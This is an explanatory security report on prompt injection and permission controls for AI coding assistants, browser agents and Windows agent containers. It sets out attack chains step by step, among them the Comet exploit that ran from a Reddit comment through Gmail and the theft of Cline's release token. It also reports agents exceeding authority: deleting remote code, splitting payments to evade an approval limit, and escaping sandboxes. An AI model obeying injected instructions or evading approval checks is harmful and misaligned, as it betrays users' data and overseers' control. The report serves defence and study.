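The usual figure of 4,000 comes from *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, by Likhith (2026) of the security company StepSecurity. That figure counts downloads, including any by automated build systems and any repeat installations, so it doesn't show how many computers received OpenClaw. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

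Likhith considered OpenClaw dangerous to install because it can run permanently in the background with wide access to the machine. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs judged the impact low because the installation did not start that background service. Plate's view fits the published package better, since the instruction added to it only installed OpenClaw, but an attacker with the same token could have published a much more harmful package.

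In the real attack, the attacker probably got in through the issue workflow, but this isn't certain. Khan found signs of tampering with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, before he had published anything, and called the workflow the most obvious way in. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes that the attacker had noticed Khan's public test and copied it. Rizwan confirms that the workflow was vulnerable and that an outsider used the exposed token, but doesn't trace how the token was stolen. The Hacker News slightly overstated the evidence when it said that the whole chain "is exactly what happened".

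Cline removed the AI workflows and says any future ones will be read-only, without shell access. Its release workflows no longer use the cache, and npm now accepts Cline's releases only through a system that needs no stored token. Likhith found that earlier legitimate releases had already used that system, so the old token was unnecessary and Cline could have revoked it sooner with little disruption.

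### Why one remedy would not have covered all three

A token limited to one repository would have stopped the leak Invariant Labs described, but it would not have protected Copilot's settings, which were in a local file. Locking such a file would not have helped Cline, because its workflow already allowed shell commands and the attacker did not need to change the assistant's permissions. Cline needed to keep public input away from any job that could affect a release. Rizwan writes that giving a model a shell in such a job is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

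Approval prompts might have interrupted the first attack if the user had read them. In the Copilot attack, the attacker switched them off, and in Cline's workflow, nobody was present to answer them.

### Why assistants ask, and how often people say yes

Coding assistants ask for approval because a single command can delete a database or publish a password, and reviewing the finished code may not reveal that this happened. Such harm can occur without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes agents that deleted remote copies of code after misreading an instruction and attempted changes to a live database. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour: the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

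Anthropic reported in that article that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. The company also found that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

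A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do sometimes read them. A better test came from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

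The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own data at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. Anthropic also ran the study to support a product change. But the fall over a session is what approval fatigue would produce, and Office users clicked through macro warnings in much the same way.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't. The sample was not representative and the survey can't explain this result, but it gives little support to the idea that awareness alone will make people read approval prompts.

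User review fails partly because approval prompts can be uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports fell into both groups. For instance, a request to run a setup script shows the script's name but not what the script will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) likewise finds that the most common prompt, a raw command on one line, gives the user the least information.

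*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who became more likely to approve with each prompt, and found that reducing the number of prompts helps only if the right ones remain. The fatigue rates were assumed, so the result can guide design but does not measure how people behave. In another of the paper's tests, an agent got around payment approval by splitting one payment into several small ones, until the researchers limited the total.

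"Always allow" is the easiest way to reduce approval prompts, but it can grant far more access than the user intends. Anthropic found that 43% of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules allowing programs such as Python, which can run any code the agent writes. Another 5% allowed every shell command.

### What a classifier changes

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a second model to review actions in place of the user. Claude Code can read files and edit those in the project folder without this review. For most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, the second model checks whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code prompts a person, or stops if nobody is there.

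The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. Text from a stranger therefore can't reach the classifier directly. This avoids the weakness in Gemini's approval step, where the attacker influenced how the user was asked for approval. A separate filter scans incoming content and warns the agent about apparent injections.

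Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, except under a configuration for US health-privacy rules.

In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. Other results depend on what it has to catch:

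| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Missed 7%, down from 12% |

The first three results come from an earlier version. The 17% represents about nine actions, so the true rate could be well above or below it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to clean up a proposed change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

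Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three current Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using Codex's automatic reviewer. This is limited evidence of how well the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks off. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and an attacker who could keep adjusting them to the current one might succeed more often.

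For most users, a classifier is better than approval prompts they barely read, but it also needs limits outside the model. For example, the exemption for project files would recreate Copilot's flaw if it covered files that control permissions. Anthropic lists changes to the agent's own permission settings among the actions to block, so the exemption has to exclude those files. A sandbox can enforce a boundary without judging each command, although Anthropic says sandboxes take more work to maintain.

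Wu and colleagues asked in a survey what would justify giving agents more autonomy, and more than half of the answers were requests for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. A token for one repository limits what an agent can do even when both the agent and its classifier are wrong.

### An audit of the code that enforces permissions

A classifier or approval prompt also depends on ordinary code to enforce the decision. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, examined that code in OpenClaw, the agent that Cline's attacker installed. From the 602 security advisories that the project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, they kept the 446 whose vulnerable source code they could recover.

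Of these advisories, 12 were critical and 134 high in severity. The largest category, with 77 advisories, was authorisation bypass, in which the program fails to check properly whether a caller is allowed to do something. Other common flaws let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder or run system commands. These are old kinds of software bug, but they can do more damage in a program with access to the shell, files and stored passwords. Training the model to refuse hostile requests would not fix a permission check that runs after the action.

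Zhang and colleagues then measured how well automated code scanners found the flaws. They wrote extra rules based on the older advisories and tested them on 217 newer ones:

| Scanner | Advisories found with standard rules | With rules written for agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

Standard rules mostly look for mistakes typical of websites, so they miss many places where an agent turns text into an action. The improvement is large even though the scoring was generous, since a scanner got credit for flagging anything in a file that the developers later changed to fix the flaw.

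The extra rules are not ready for routine use. On OpenClaw's current code, each scanner produced more than 3,400 warnings. One reviewer checked 50 and judged only six, or 12%, to be real examples of the pattern the rule described. The study also covers a single agent, and its advisories include only disclosed flaws.

Scanners worked least well where correct behaviour depended on what the designers intended. A scanner can't detect that a list of forbidden commands is missing an entry unless someone has specified what the list should contain. Zhang and colleagues chose what to look for by asking what attacker-controlled data crosses each trust boundary, what privileged operation follows, and which component stands between them. Developers can ask the same questions about an assistant before they connect it to a repository.

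## AI in the web browser: one assistant across all signed-in sites

An assistant in a web browser can use every site where the user has already signed in, which may include their mail, bank and employer, without the separate token that a coding assistant needs for each service. This access is much of its appeal. In *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Anthropic recommends its browser assistant for internal dashboards, older systems and supplier portals that have no other connection to its models. But the same access lets an assistant carry data across a boundary that browsers have enforced between websites since the 1990s.

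### What the same-origin policy stops

When someone signs in to a website, the site usually gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests. The site treats a request carrying that cookie as coming from the signed-in person. The browser also runs scripts, which are small programs in the pages it opens, and strangers write many of those pages. Without a rule to prevent it, a script on a gossip site could make the browser fetch the visitor's webmail with the mail cookie attached, then read the messages.

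The same-origin policy stops a script running in a page from one origin from reading data from another. An origin is the combination of a protocol (such as https), a host name (such as mail.example.com) and a port number. The script can still cause some requests to other origins, for example by loading an image, but it can't read the contents of the replies. A site can choose to share data through cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), in which its server names the origins that may read its replies.

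The same-origin policy restricts scripts but doesn't stop the user from moving data between sites. A person can read an email in one tab and type its contents into a comment box in another. A browser assistant can do the same because it reads pages, opens new ones with the user's cookies, clicks and types. If a stranger's text steers it, the assistant can copy a private email onto a public page, even though no script has read another site's data and the browser's code has worked correctly. The assistant is then a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority, and it holds the user's authority at every signed-in site.

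A browser also supplies all three parts of the lethal trifecta before anyone adds a tool. Signed-in pages contain private data, strangers write much of the web, and the assistant can send data out through almost any form or web address.

### A Reddit comment that reached Gmail

Comet is a browser with a built-in assistant, made by the AI search company Perplexity. In July 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that Comet passed page text to its model without separating it from the user's request. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib exploited this flaw by hiding instructions in a Reddit comment, behind a spoiler tag that covers text until a reader clicks on it. The user only had to press the button for summarising the page to trigger the attack.

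| Step | Privilege it used |
| --- | --- |
| The attacker posts a comment containing instructions | Any Reddit user may comment |
| The user asks for a summary, and the model receives the comment | The assistant's access to the open page |
| The assistant opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads their email address | The user's Perplexity login |
| The assistant asks Perplexity to email a one-time login code | Anyone who knows the address may request a code |
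| The assistant opens Gmail and reads the code | The user's Gmail login |
| The assistant posts the address and code in reply to the comment | The user's Reddit login |

The attacker could then read the reply and take over the Perplexity account.

The browser kept different domains separate, as it should, but this made the attack possible instead of preventing it. The user was already signed in to Perplexity, so the site would not normally have offered a login page. The instructions therefore gave the domain name with a dot at the end. This address still led to Perplexity, but the browser treated it as a different domain where the user had not signed in.

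Perplexity issued a first fix on 27 July, two days after Brave's report, and Brave found it incomplete the next day. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed, and Brave published its findings a week later. Tests after publication showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again.

Brave's team later disclosed similar problems elsewhere. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib says these showed that Comet was not an isolated case of bad practice. Sahib also says that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas. When Brave described two more bugs in October 2025, Willison noted it was unclear whether the vendors had fixed them.

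Chaikin and Sahib suggest that the browser should mark page text as untrusted, check the model's proposed actions against the user's request, ask the user before sensitive steps, and keep the assistant's powerful mode separate from ordinary browsing. Separating the modes would have given the most protection in this case. Summarising a Reddit thread requires only the thread's text, and if the summary button had been unable to open other pages, the attacker could have done no more than falsify the summary. Marking the text as untrusted, which researchers also proposed for Copilot, would have given weaker protection.

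### Chrome's limits on sites and actions

The design problem is harder when the user wants the assistant to visit several sites. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025), a member of Chrome's security team, describes Google's approach for Gemini in Chrome. Parker acknowledges that an unrestricted agent under an attacker's control would in effect bypass Site Isolation, the Chrome feature that keeps different websites in separate processes.

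The design gives each task two lists of origins. The agent may read pages from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones. The planning model can propose a new origin, but a separate gating function, which receives no untrusted web content, decides whether the task needs it. Chrome withholds content from unlisted origins from the agent, including advertisements and other material embedded in a listed page.

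The lists also limit where data can go, because the agent can enter data only on read-writable sites. To prevent leaks through web addresses, as in the attacks on Copilot and Gemini, Chrome accepts an address written by the model only if it is known and public. Chrome also vets a page that navigates to a new origin on its own, which matters because a redirect got past Google's address check in Gemini's phone app.

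A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each proposed action and can veto it. Like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, the critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered page content. Parker says the idea came partly from CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that a later section explains. After a veto, the planning model tries again. If it keeps failing, it can return control to the user.

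Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services, and before the agent signs in with a saved password. The model never sees the password. The agent should pause before making a purchase, sending a message or taking another consequential step, but Parker writes only that it "will try to pause", because a model has to recognise some of these steps. A classifier also scans each page for injected instructions.

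Much of this protection depends on models, even though the browser enforces the result. If an origin isn't on the list, Chrome can withhold its content whatever the planning model does. But a variant of the critic decides whether to add a new origin, and it can make mistakes. An attacker who can't reach the critic may still get the planning model to propose an action that looks relevant to the task.

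The first release also tracked only the read-writable list, and Google planned to tune the rest of the design after seeing how the limits affected real tasks.

### A shopping task under the full design

If a user asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the agent needs to read the recipe site and use a grocery shop where the user has an account. The gating function therefore makes the recipe site read-only and the grocery shop read-writable.

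| What the agent tries to do | Under the site limits | What else might stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the ingredients | Permitted | |
| Post a comment under the recipe | Forbidden, because the site is read-only | |
| Read an advertisement from another company's server | Forbidden, because Chrome withholds it | |
| Put flour in the basket | Permitted | |
| Open the user's webmail | Forbidden, unless the gating function wrongly adds it | The critic |
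| Choose an overpriced brand that a hostile review recommends | Permitted | The critic or the page scanner, if either detects the problem |
| Copy the user's home address into a public product review | Permitted, because both are on the shop's site | The critic, or a request for confirmation |
| Pay | Permitted | The user, who has to confirm or complete the payment |

The limits would have stopped the Comet attack, because summarising a Reddit page doesn't require opening Gmail. They offer much less protection against an attack that stays within one site. For example, a shop's product reviews come from strangers but usually share an origin with the customer's address and order history. The same-origin policy doesn't separate them either, so shops have long had to make sure that reviews can't contain working scripts, but they can't remove every sentence that might influence a model.

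Site limits also protect less when a task needs two sensitive sites. To find a receipt in the user's mail and request a refund from the shop, for example, the agent has to read the mailbox and write on the shop's site. A hostile email could then contain instructions to paste other messages into the refund form. Making the mailbox read-only wouldn't prevent this, but it would stop the agent from sending mail.

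A finer limit would cover particular actions within a site, such as commenting on one GitLab issue. Such a rule is hard to enforce because a browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, which mean different things on every page. ceLLMate, a research system described by Christodorescu and colleagues, instead checks the requests the browser sends to a site's server. A request to post a comment looks different from a request to delete a project, whichever button the agent pressed. Website developers must supply information about their sites' requests, and researchers still have to work out how to derive the right rules from a user's instruction.

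### Published attack success rates

Parker describes automated tests against malicious sites but gives no success rates. Anthropic has published rates for its browser products since 2025. Jeffrey reports Anthropic's August 2025 test figures in *Claude for Chrome arrives despite 11% prompt injection success rate*. Anthropic published the November figures with an expanded release of the extension, and the July 2026 figures in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. A later system card covers Claude Fable 5.1.

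| Test | Attacker and attempts | Model | Success without the safeguards | Success with them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Anthropic's own attacks | Claude for Chrome pilot | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Adaptive program, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | Professional testers' attacks, 10 attempts in each of 129 environments | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
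| July 2026 | Same | Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1 card | Professional testers' attacks, 10 attempts in each of 110 environments | Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1 card | Same | Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| Fable 5.1 card | Same | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |

An environment is a prepared task with an attack in the material the agent has to read. The November safeguards scanned incoming content for injections and changed the model's behaviour when they found one. The 2026 safeguards are those of auto mode, which uses scanners that Anthropic calls probes to check incoming content. Anthropic ran the 2026 tests in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, which can also use a browser. Cowork always runs the probes, so the rates without safeguards apply only to the model, not to a product anyone can use.

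A product team can't assume that upgrading to a more capable model will improve security. In July, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time without safeguards, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5, a cheaper and less capable model.

The model that answers may also differ from the one the team chose. Fable 5.1 has classifiers that block some cybersecurity requests and pass them to the older Opus 4.8. In the browser test, this happened in 11% of attempts, and those redirected attempts accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. About one in six of them succeeded, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of those Fable 5.1 handled entirely itself. The difference may partly reflect the kinds of attack that trigger the switch. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November,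 still passes such requests to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1.

### Why the rates don't form a trend line

Anthropic's November 2025 and July 2026 results in the table come from tests with different attacks, so the rise from 8.0% to 31.5% in the rate without safeguards does not show that its agents became less secure. Newer models had reached 0% on Anthropic's original browser test even without safeguards, so the company replaced it with a harder one. Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 let through 16.7% of attacks on a harder test, compared with the 1.4% published that November. Anthropic had also changed its grading and some of the model's settings in the meantime, so the attacks may not explain the whole difference.

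A model's settings alone can greatly affect how often attacks succeed. In the July test, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time when the model reasoned at length before acting and 17.8% of the time when it did not.

The rates also measure different things. The November figures are percentages of the attacks that the model encountered, because an agent sometimes finishes a task without opening the hostile page. For the 2026 system cards, Anthropic chose environments where the model always encounters the attack. The rate also depends on whether one counts attempts or environments. For Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 81 of 129 environments (63%).

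An attacker is more likely to succeed with more attempts, and the worked example later calculates by how much. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, while an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. That benchmark covered prompt injection in general, so its figures aren't comparable with the browser rates.

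Results also vary by type of product. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in one restricted coding environment. When the same model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards.

An attacker who can adapt is a harder test than a fixed set of attacks. For the Fable 5.1 card, testers developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them against newer models. The 0% for Fable 5.1 therefore shows that auto mode stopped attacks tuned to an older model. The sample was also small enough that, even with no successes in 110 environments, the true success rate in similar environments could be almost 3% on the usual statistical estimate.

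These tests are most useful for comparing models within one table, where the attacks and scoring are the same. A buyer who compares one developer's 1% with another's 5% learns very little without knowing who attacked, how often, and what defences were running.

### Whether a low rate justifies broad access

Anthropic has widened access to its browser agent as its results improved. The August 2025 pilot admitted 1,000 subscribers, blocked financial sites by default and required approval for high-risk actions such as purchases. In November Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers. By 2026 it was available on every paid plan, and Claude could act without asking each time if a classifier rated the action safe and consistent with the request. Anthropic says its defences give it "the confidence" to do this.

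There is a reasonable case for that decision. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how a target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts give defenders more chances to notice an attack. Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. An attack on auto mode also has to pass both the scanners and the action classifier. The main alternative, asking the user about every step, works poorly when people accept almost every request. The headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* claims more than Anthropic does, although the article makes clear that the 0% holds only with auto mode.

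Willison called the pilot's remaining 11.2% attack success rate "catastrophic" and in October 2025 said he remained deeply sceptical of browser agents as a category. Christodorescu and colleagues explain why even a much lower rate might not satisfy a security engineer. If a check correctly denies access 99% of the time, attackers can search for the inputs that get through the other 1% of the time, rather than choosing inputs at random. Once they find one that works, they can reuse it or put it on a page that thousands of people visit. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that a 1% success rate was still a meaningful risk, and OpenAI acknowledged the following month that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

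Much of the disagreement is about how well an attacker can prepare. Anyone with a paid Claude plan can practise on their own account, as attackers could with Copilot, and the victim's employer would not see the failed attempts. Anthropic might notice them, since they pass through its servers.

A test of coding agents shows how much an attacker's success can depend on its preparation. Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 without safeguards. The company then trained a stronger version for longer on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model in the same 40 scenarios. With the probes running, the rate rose from 0.39% to 18.21%. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong because it trained on the scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each. The test also left out auto mode's action classifier,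 and its results don't predict what would happen in a browser.

Willison's word fitted an agent that failed one time in nine, but applying it unchanged to the 2026 products would be unfair because they are much harder to hijack. However, the published rates describe known attacks, and a signed-in browser also exposes the user to new ones. A low rate is a good reason to let an agent fill a shopping basket, where the user can still check the order, but a weak reason to let it read a mailbox during a task unrelated to mail.

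Administrators on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can restrict Claude in Chrome to approved domains. If a company approves only a supplier's portal, a hostile page there might still cause Claude to place a wrong order, but it can't use Claude to open an employee's webmail.

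## Windows: separate accounts and containers for AI agents

An AI agent on a PC can open local files and run programs as well as visit websites. The damage it can do depends largely on which Windows account it runs under. In October 2025 Microsoft announced separate accounts for agents on Windows 11, and a year later it released containers that limit the files and network addresses an agent can use. Both measures restrict an agent more than Windows restricts an ordinary program, but an agent still needs access to some of the user's documents to be useful.

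### What a program can do when it runs as the user

A program normally inherits the permissions of the Windows account that starts it, as ilsoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* explains. So does any process the program starts. An agent running as the user can therefore access everything a Word macro or a coding assistant can, including the folders that hold browser cookies and login keys.

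Windows has long separated users better than it separates one user's programs. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) therefore proposed treating an agent like another person who uses the PC. The agent has its own account and starts with few permissions. The user shares files with that account as they would with a relative or coworker, and can withdraw access at any time. Agents also need a digital signature from a trusted source, so that Windows can block an agent that misbehaves.

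### The preview of late 2025

Microsoft first applied this design to Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls through ordinary programs to do jobs such as sorting photos, updating documents or sending email. In November 2025, Microsoft began releasing the agent to Windows Insiders, who test early versions of Windows. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the setting the agent required was off by default. Only an administrator could turn it on, and doing so applied it to everyone who used the PC.

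Windows then created a standard account for the agent and set up an agent workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop. The agent could work there while the user did something else. Microsoft said it would treat the workspace as a security boundary and fix flaws in that boundary under its usual policy.

| | Ordinary program running as the user | Agent in the workspace |
| --- | --- | --- |
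| Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos | Can read and change them | Can read and change them once Windows grants access |
| The rest of the user's profile, such as browser data | Can read and change it | No access by default |
| Folders open to every account on the PC | Has access | Has access |
| Installed programs | All those available to the user | Those installed for all users or for the agent |
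| The user's open windows | Can often see or control them | Limited view and control |
| Account shown in activity records | The user's | The agent's |

A separate account prevents a hijacked agent from simply copying the browser's cookies and using them to enter the user's bank account. It also lets investigators tell whether the user or the agent deleted a file, which is difficult when both use the same account.

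### What the six folders expose

Many people keep tax returns, contracts and passport scans in Documents or on the desktop, while Downloads collects files that strangers wrote. Access to the six folders therefore gives an agent private data and untrusted content, two parts of the lethal trifecta. Copilot Actions could supply the third, an outbound channel, because sending email was one of its intended uses.

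Suppose a user downloads a supplier's price list and asks an agent to put the prices into a spreadsheet. Hidden text in the price list could lead the agent to open a tax return and email it to an attacker. Windows would allow both actions because the agent has permission to read the folder containing the tax return and to use the mail program.

An agent with permission to change files could also alter the bank details on an invoice or delete family photos. It could leave a program with a familiar name in a folder that both accounts can change, such as the user's desktop. If the user opened that program, it would run under the user's account, with access to everything the agent's account could not reach.

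Microsoft warned that injected content could lead to "data exfiltration or malware installation", and advised people to understand the security implications before turning the setting on. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature* summarised this as a warning that poor controls might create risks that outweigh the benefits.

The warning stated the risk openly, but it left much of the decision to someone poorly placed to make it. A user can't inspect every downloaded file for hidden instructions, and an administrator of a shared PC could accept the risk on behalf of people who never saw the warning.

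### Consent for each agent

The first version of the preview also fell short of Microsoft's principle that an agent should receive only what the user explicitly permits. With the setting on, Windows gave an agent access to the six folders when it needed files there. A user could keep the agent out of those folders only by turning the whole setting off.

Microsoft changed this in preview builds it documented in December 2025. Windows now prompts the user for consent when an agent requests the folders, and each agent has a settings page where the user can choose to always allow access, be asked every time, or never allow it. Windows also prompts the user before an agent uses a connector, an MCP server that links it to an app or system tool.

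A user can now give one agent access to files and refuse another. But Microsoft describes each option as covering all six folders, so someone who wants help sorting holiday photos may have to give the agent access to their tax returns too. Microsoft says on the same page that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound", and "Allow always" doesn't meet that standard. "Ask every time" comes closer, but users can start to pay less attention when prompts are frequent, as happened with coding assistants.

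For a single job, a cautious user could refuse the agent access to the six folders and copy the one file it needs into a public folder. Agent accounts can already access public folders, but so can everyone else who uses the PC.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) can set finer limits. A developer can put a model-written program, a plugin, a tool or the whole agent inside a container. Microsoft announced an early preview in June 2026 and made the containers generally available on Windows 11 on 7 October.

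The developer writes a policy listing which files the contained software may read, which it may change and which network destinations it may contact. MXC translates the policy into settings for the container, and the operating system enforces them while the software runs. The agent can't edit the policy, so it can't grant itself more access. GitHub Copilot in VS Code lacked this protection.

*Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's October announcement, gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to change the site's code and run development tools. It may also need to read the live server's configuration to understand how the site works. Without limits, it might change that configuration to finish faster, and break the site. If a policy makes the configuration read-only, the container should block the change, whether it came from an attacker's instruction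 or the model's mistake.

Developers can choose from four kinds of container, which Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes:

| Container | How it separates the software | Typical use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process | Restricts a process inside the user's environment | Running generated code quickly |
| Session | Provides a separate account, desktop and clipboard | Long jobs and work in graphical programs |
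| WSL | Runs a Linux environment on Windows | Linux development tools |
| Micro-VM (experimental) | Uses hardware virtualisation | Riskier operations |

The session container resembles the 2025 workspace. The micro-VM uses more computing resources than a process container but is harder to escape. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) justifies the micro-VM partly by citing research in which language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes.

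A policy that is too strict stops the agent from working, so MXC has three modes to help developers adjust the policy. Enforcement mode blocks anything outside the policy. Learning mode also blocks it and records the attempt. Permissive mode records the attempt but lets it through, unless another Windows protection stops it. These records help developers find missing permissions, but approving everything in them may give the agent access it doesn't need. If a team forgets to switch out of Permissive mode, the policy won't restrict the agent.

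Before the October release, Microsoft told developers on GitHub not to treat any MXC profile as a security boundary, because some of the policies its tools generated allowed too much. It promised to correct those policies before wider release. The preview also couldn't yet block named folders or filter network hosts on Windows. *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (Nair, 2026) describes a "Deny" option for folders, so Microsoft appears to have filled at least one of these gaps. A team should still test its own policy by trying to open a forbidden file and contact a forbidden address.

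### Agents outside the container

MXC policies apply only to agents that support MXC. At release, these included GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, OpenClaw, Replit, LM Studio and Unsloth AI, according to Infobae. Anthropic's Claude Code, Perplexity, Manus and Nous Research's Hermes planned to add support later, and may have their own sandboxes in the meantime.

Support can also be partial. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes an agent that runs in the user's session, while its tool calls and generated code can run in containers. If a developer leaves one tool outside, that tool may keep the user's full access. A threat model therefore needs to record which parts run inside a container, since a list of supported agents doesn't show this.

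Companies also have to deal with agents they never approved. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) cites a PagerDuty survey of 1,250 professionals at large companies, in which 66% had used AI tools against company policy. In November, Microsoft (2026) released a public preview of a control for unapproved agents in Intune, its service for managing company devices. If a PC has a forbidden agent, administrators can mark the PC as non-compliant and block its access to company resources until the employee removes the agent.

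### What a correct policy still permits

In Microsoft's website example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a bug report that the agent reads. The container would stop the agent from changing the server configuration, but the agent is allowed to change the site's code, so it could add a backdoor. If nobody noticed the change, it would go live with the next release.

The read-only configuration file could also leak. Such files sometimes contain passwords, and the agent is allowed to read this one and write to the code repository. If the repository is public, any password copied into it would become public once the change is uploaded.

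Network limits have a similar weakness. An agent that uploads code to GitHub needs network access to GitHub, where the attacker can have an account too. A rule that permits the whole site allows traffic to the attacker's repository as well as the company's.

These gaps need controls outside MXC. A token limited to one repository could not be used to upload code to the attacker's repository, a reviewer could catch the backdoor, and developers can keep passwords out of any file the agent may read. MXC is still useful because it protects the rest of the computer if those controls fail.

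In October 2026 Microsoft also announced Dynamic Permissions, which is meant to give company agents only the authority an approved task needs, and only while the task lasts. This would suit an assistant that needs different access for each request. But Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) notes that an agent with appropriate access can still encounter a malicious instruction in an external document. Narrower or shorter permissions don't help if the instruction asks for something the current task also requires, such as changing a file the agent is already editing.

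### Copilot's access to the PC

When Microsoft previewed a new taskbar search in October 2025, it said that the search did not give Copilot access to the user's content. On 7 October 2026, it announced that, with the user's permission, Copilot would be able to read local files and recent activity and carry out actions in Windows.

Jacob Andreou, who runs Copilot, demonstrated this with a request from his accountant. Copilot found the tax documents in several folders, renamed them, put them in a ZIP file and attached it to a draft email. It waited for his approval before sending the email.

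Infobae reports that Copilot will have three separate switches. One lets it read files and recent activity, one lets it act in Windows, and one lets it use models that run on the PC. Separating reading from acting is a sensible use of least privilege, because someone who only wants help finding a document doesn't need an assistant that can move or send it.

Turning on only the reading switch still carries the risks of a read-only mail summariser. The switch also appears to be broad, so by itself it wouldn't let someone share their tax folder but withhold their medical letters.

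The third switch concerns whether requests run on the PC or remotely. According to *Microsoft insiste avec Copilot*, an article on the French site Developpez, Microsoft's software will send simple or confidential requests to local models and harder ones to remote models such as Claude. This can keep some data on the PC, but local models are also vulnerable to prompt injection.

The pause before sending is well placed because the user reviews one important action just before data would leave. But a ZIP file hides its contents. If a forged message from the "accountant" had also asked for a passport scan, the user would have seen a plausible email with one attachment, and would have had to check the address and open the file to catch the problem. The pause is also much stronger if Windows enforces it than if the model controls when it happens. For Copilot Actions in 2025, Microsoft promised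 only that the agent "may request" approval for sensitive steps.

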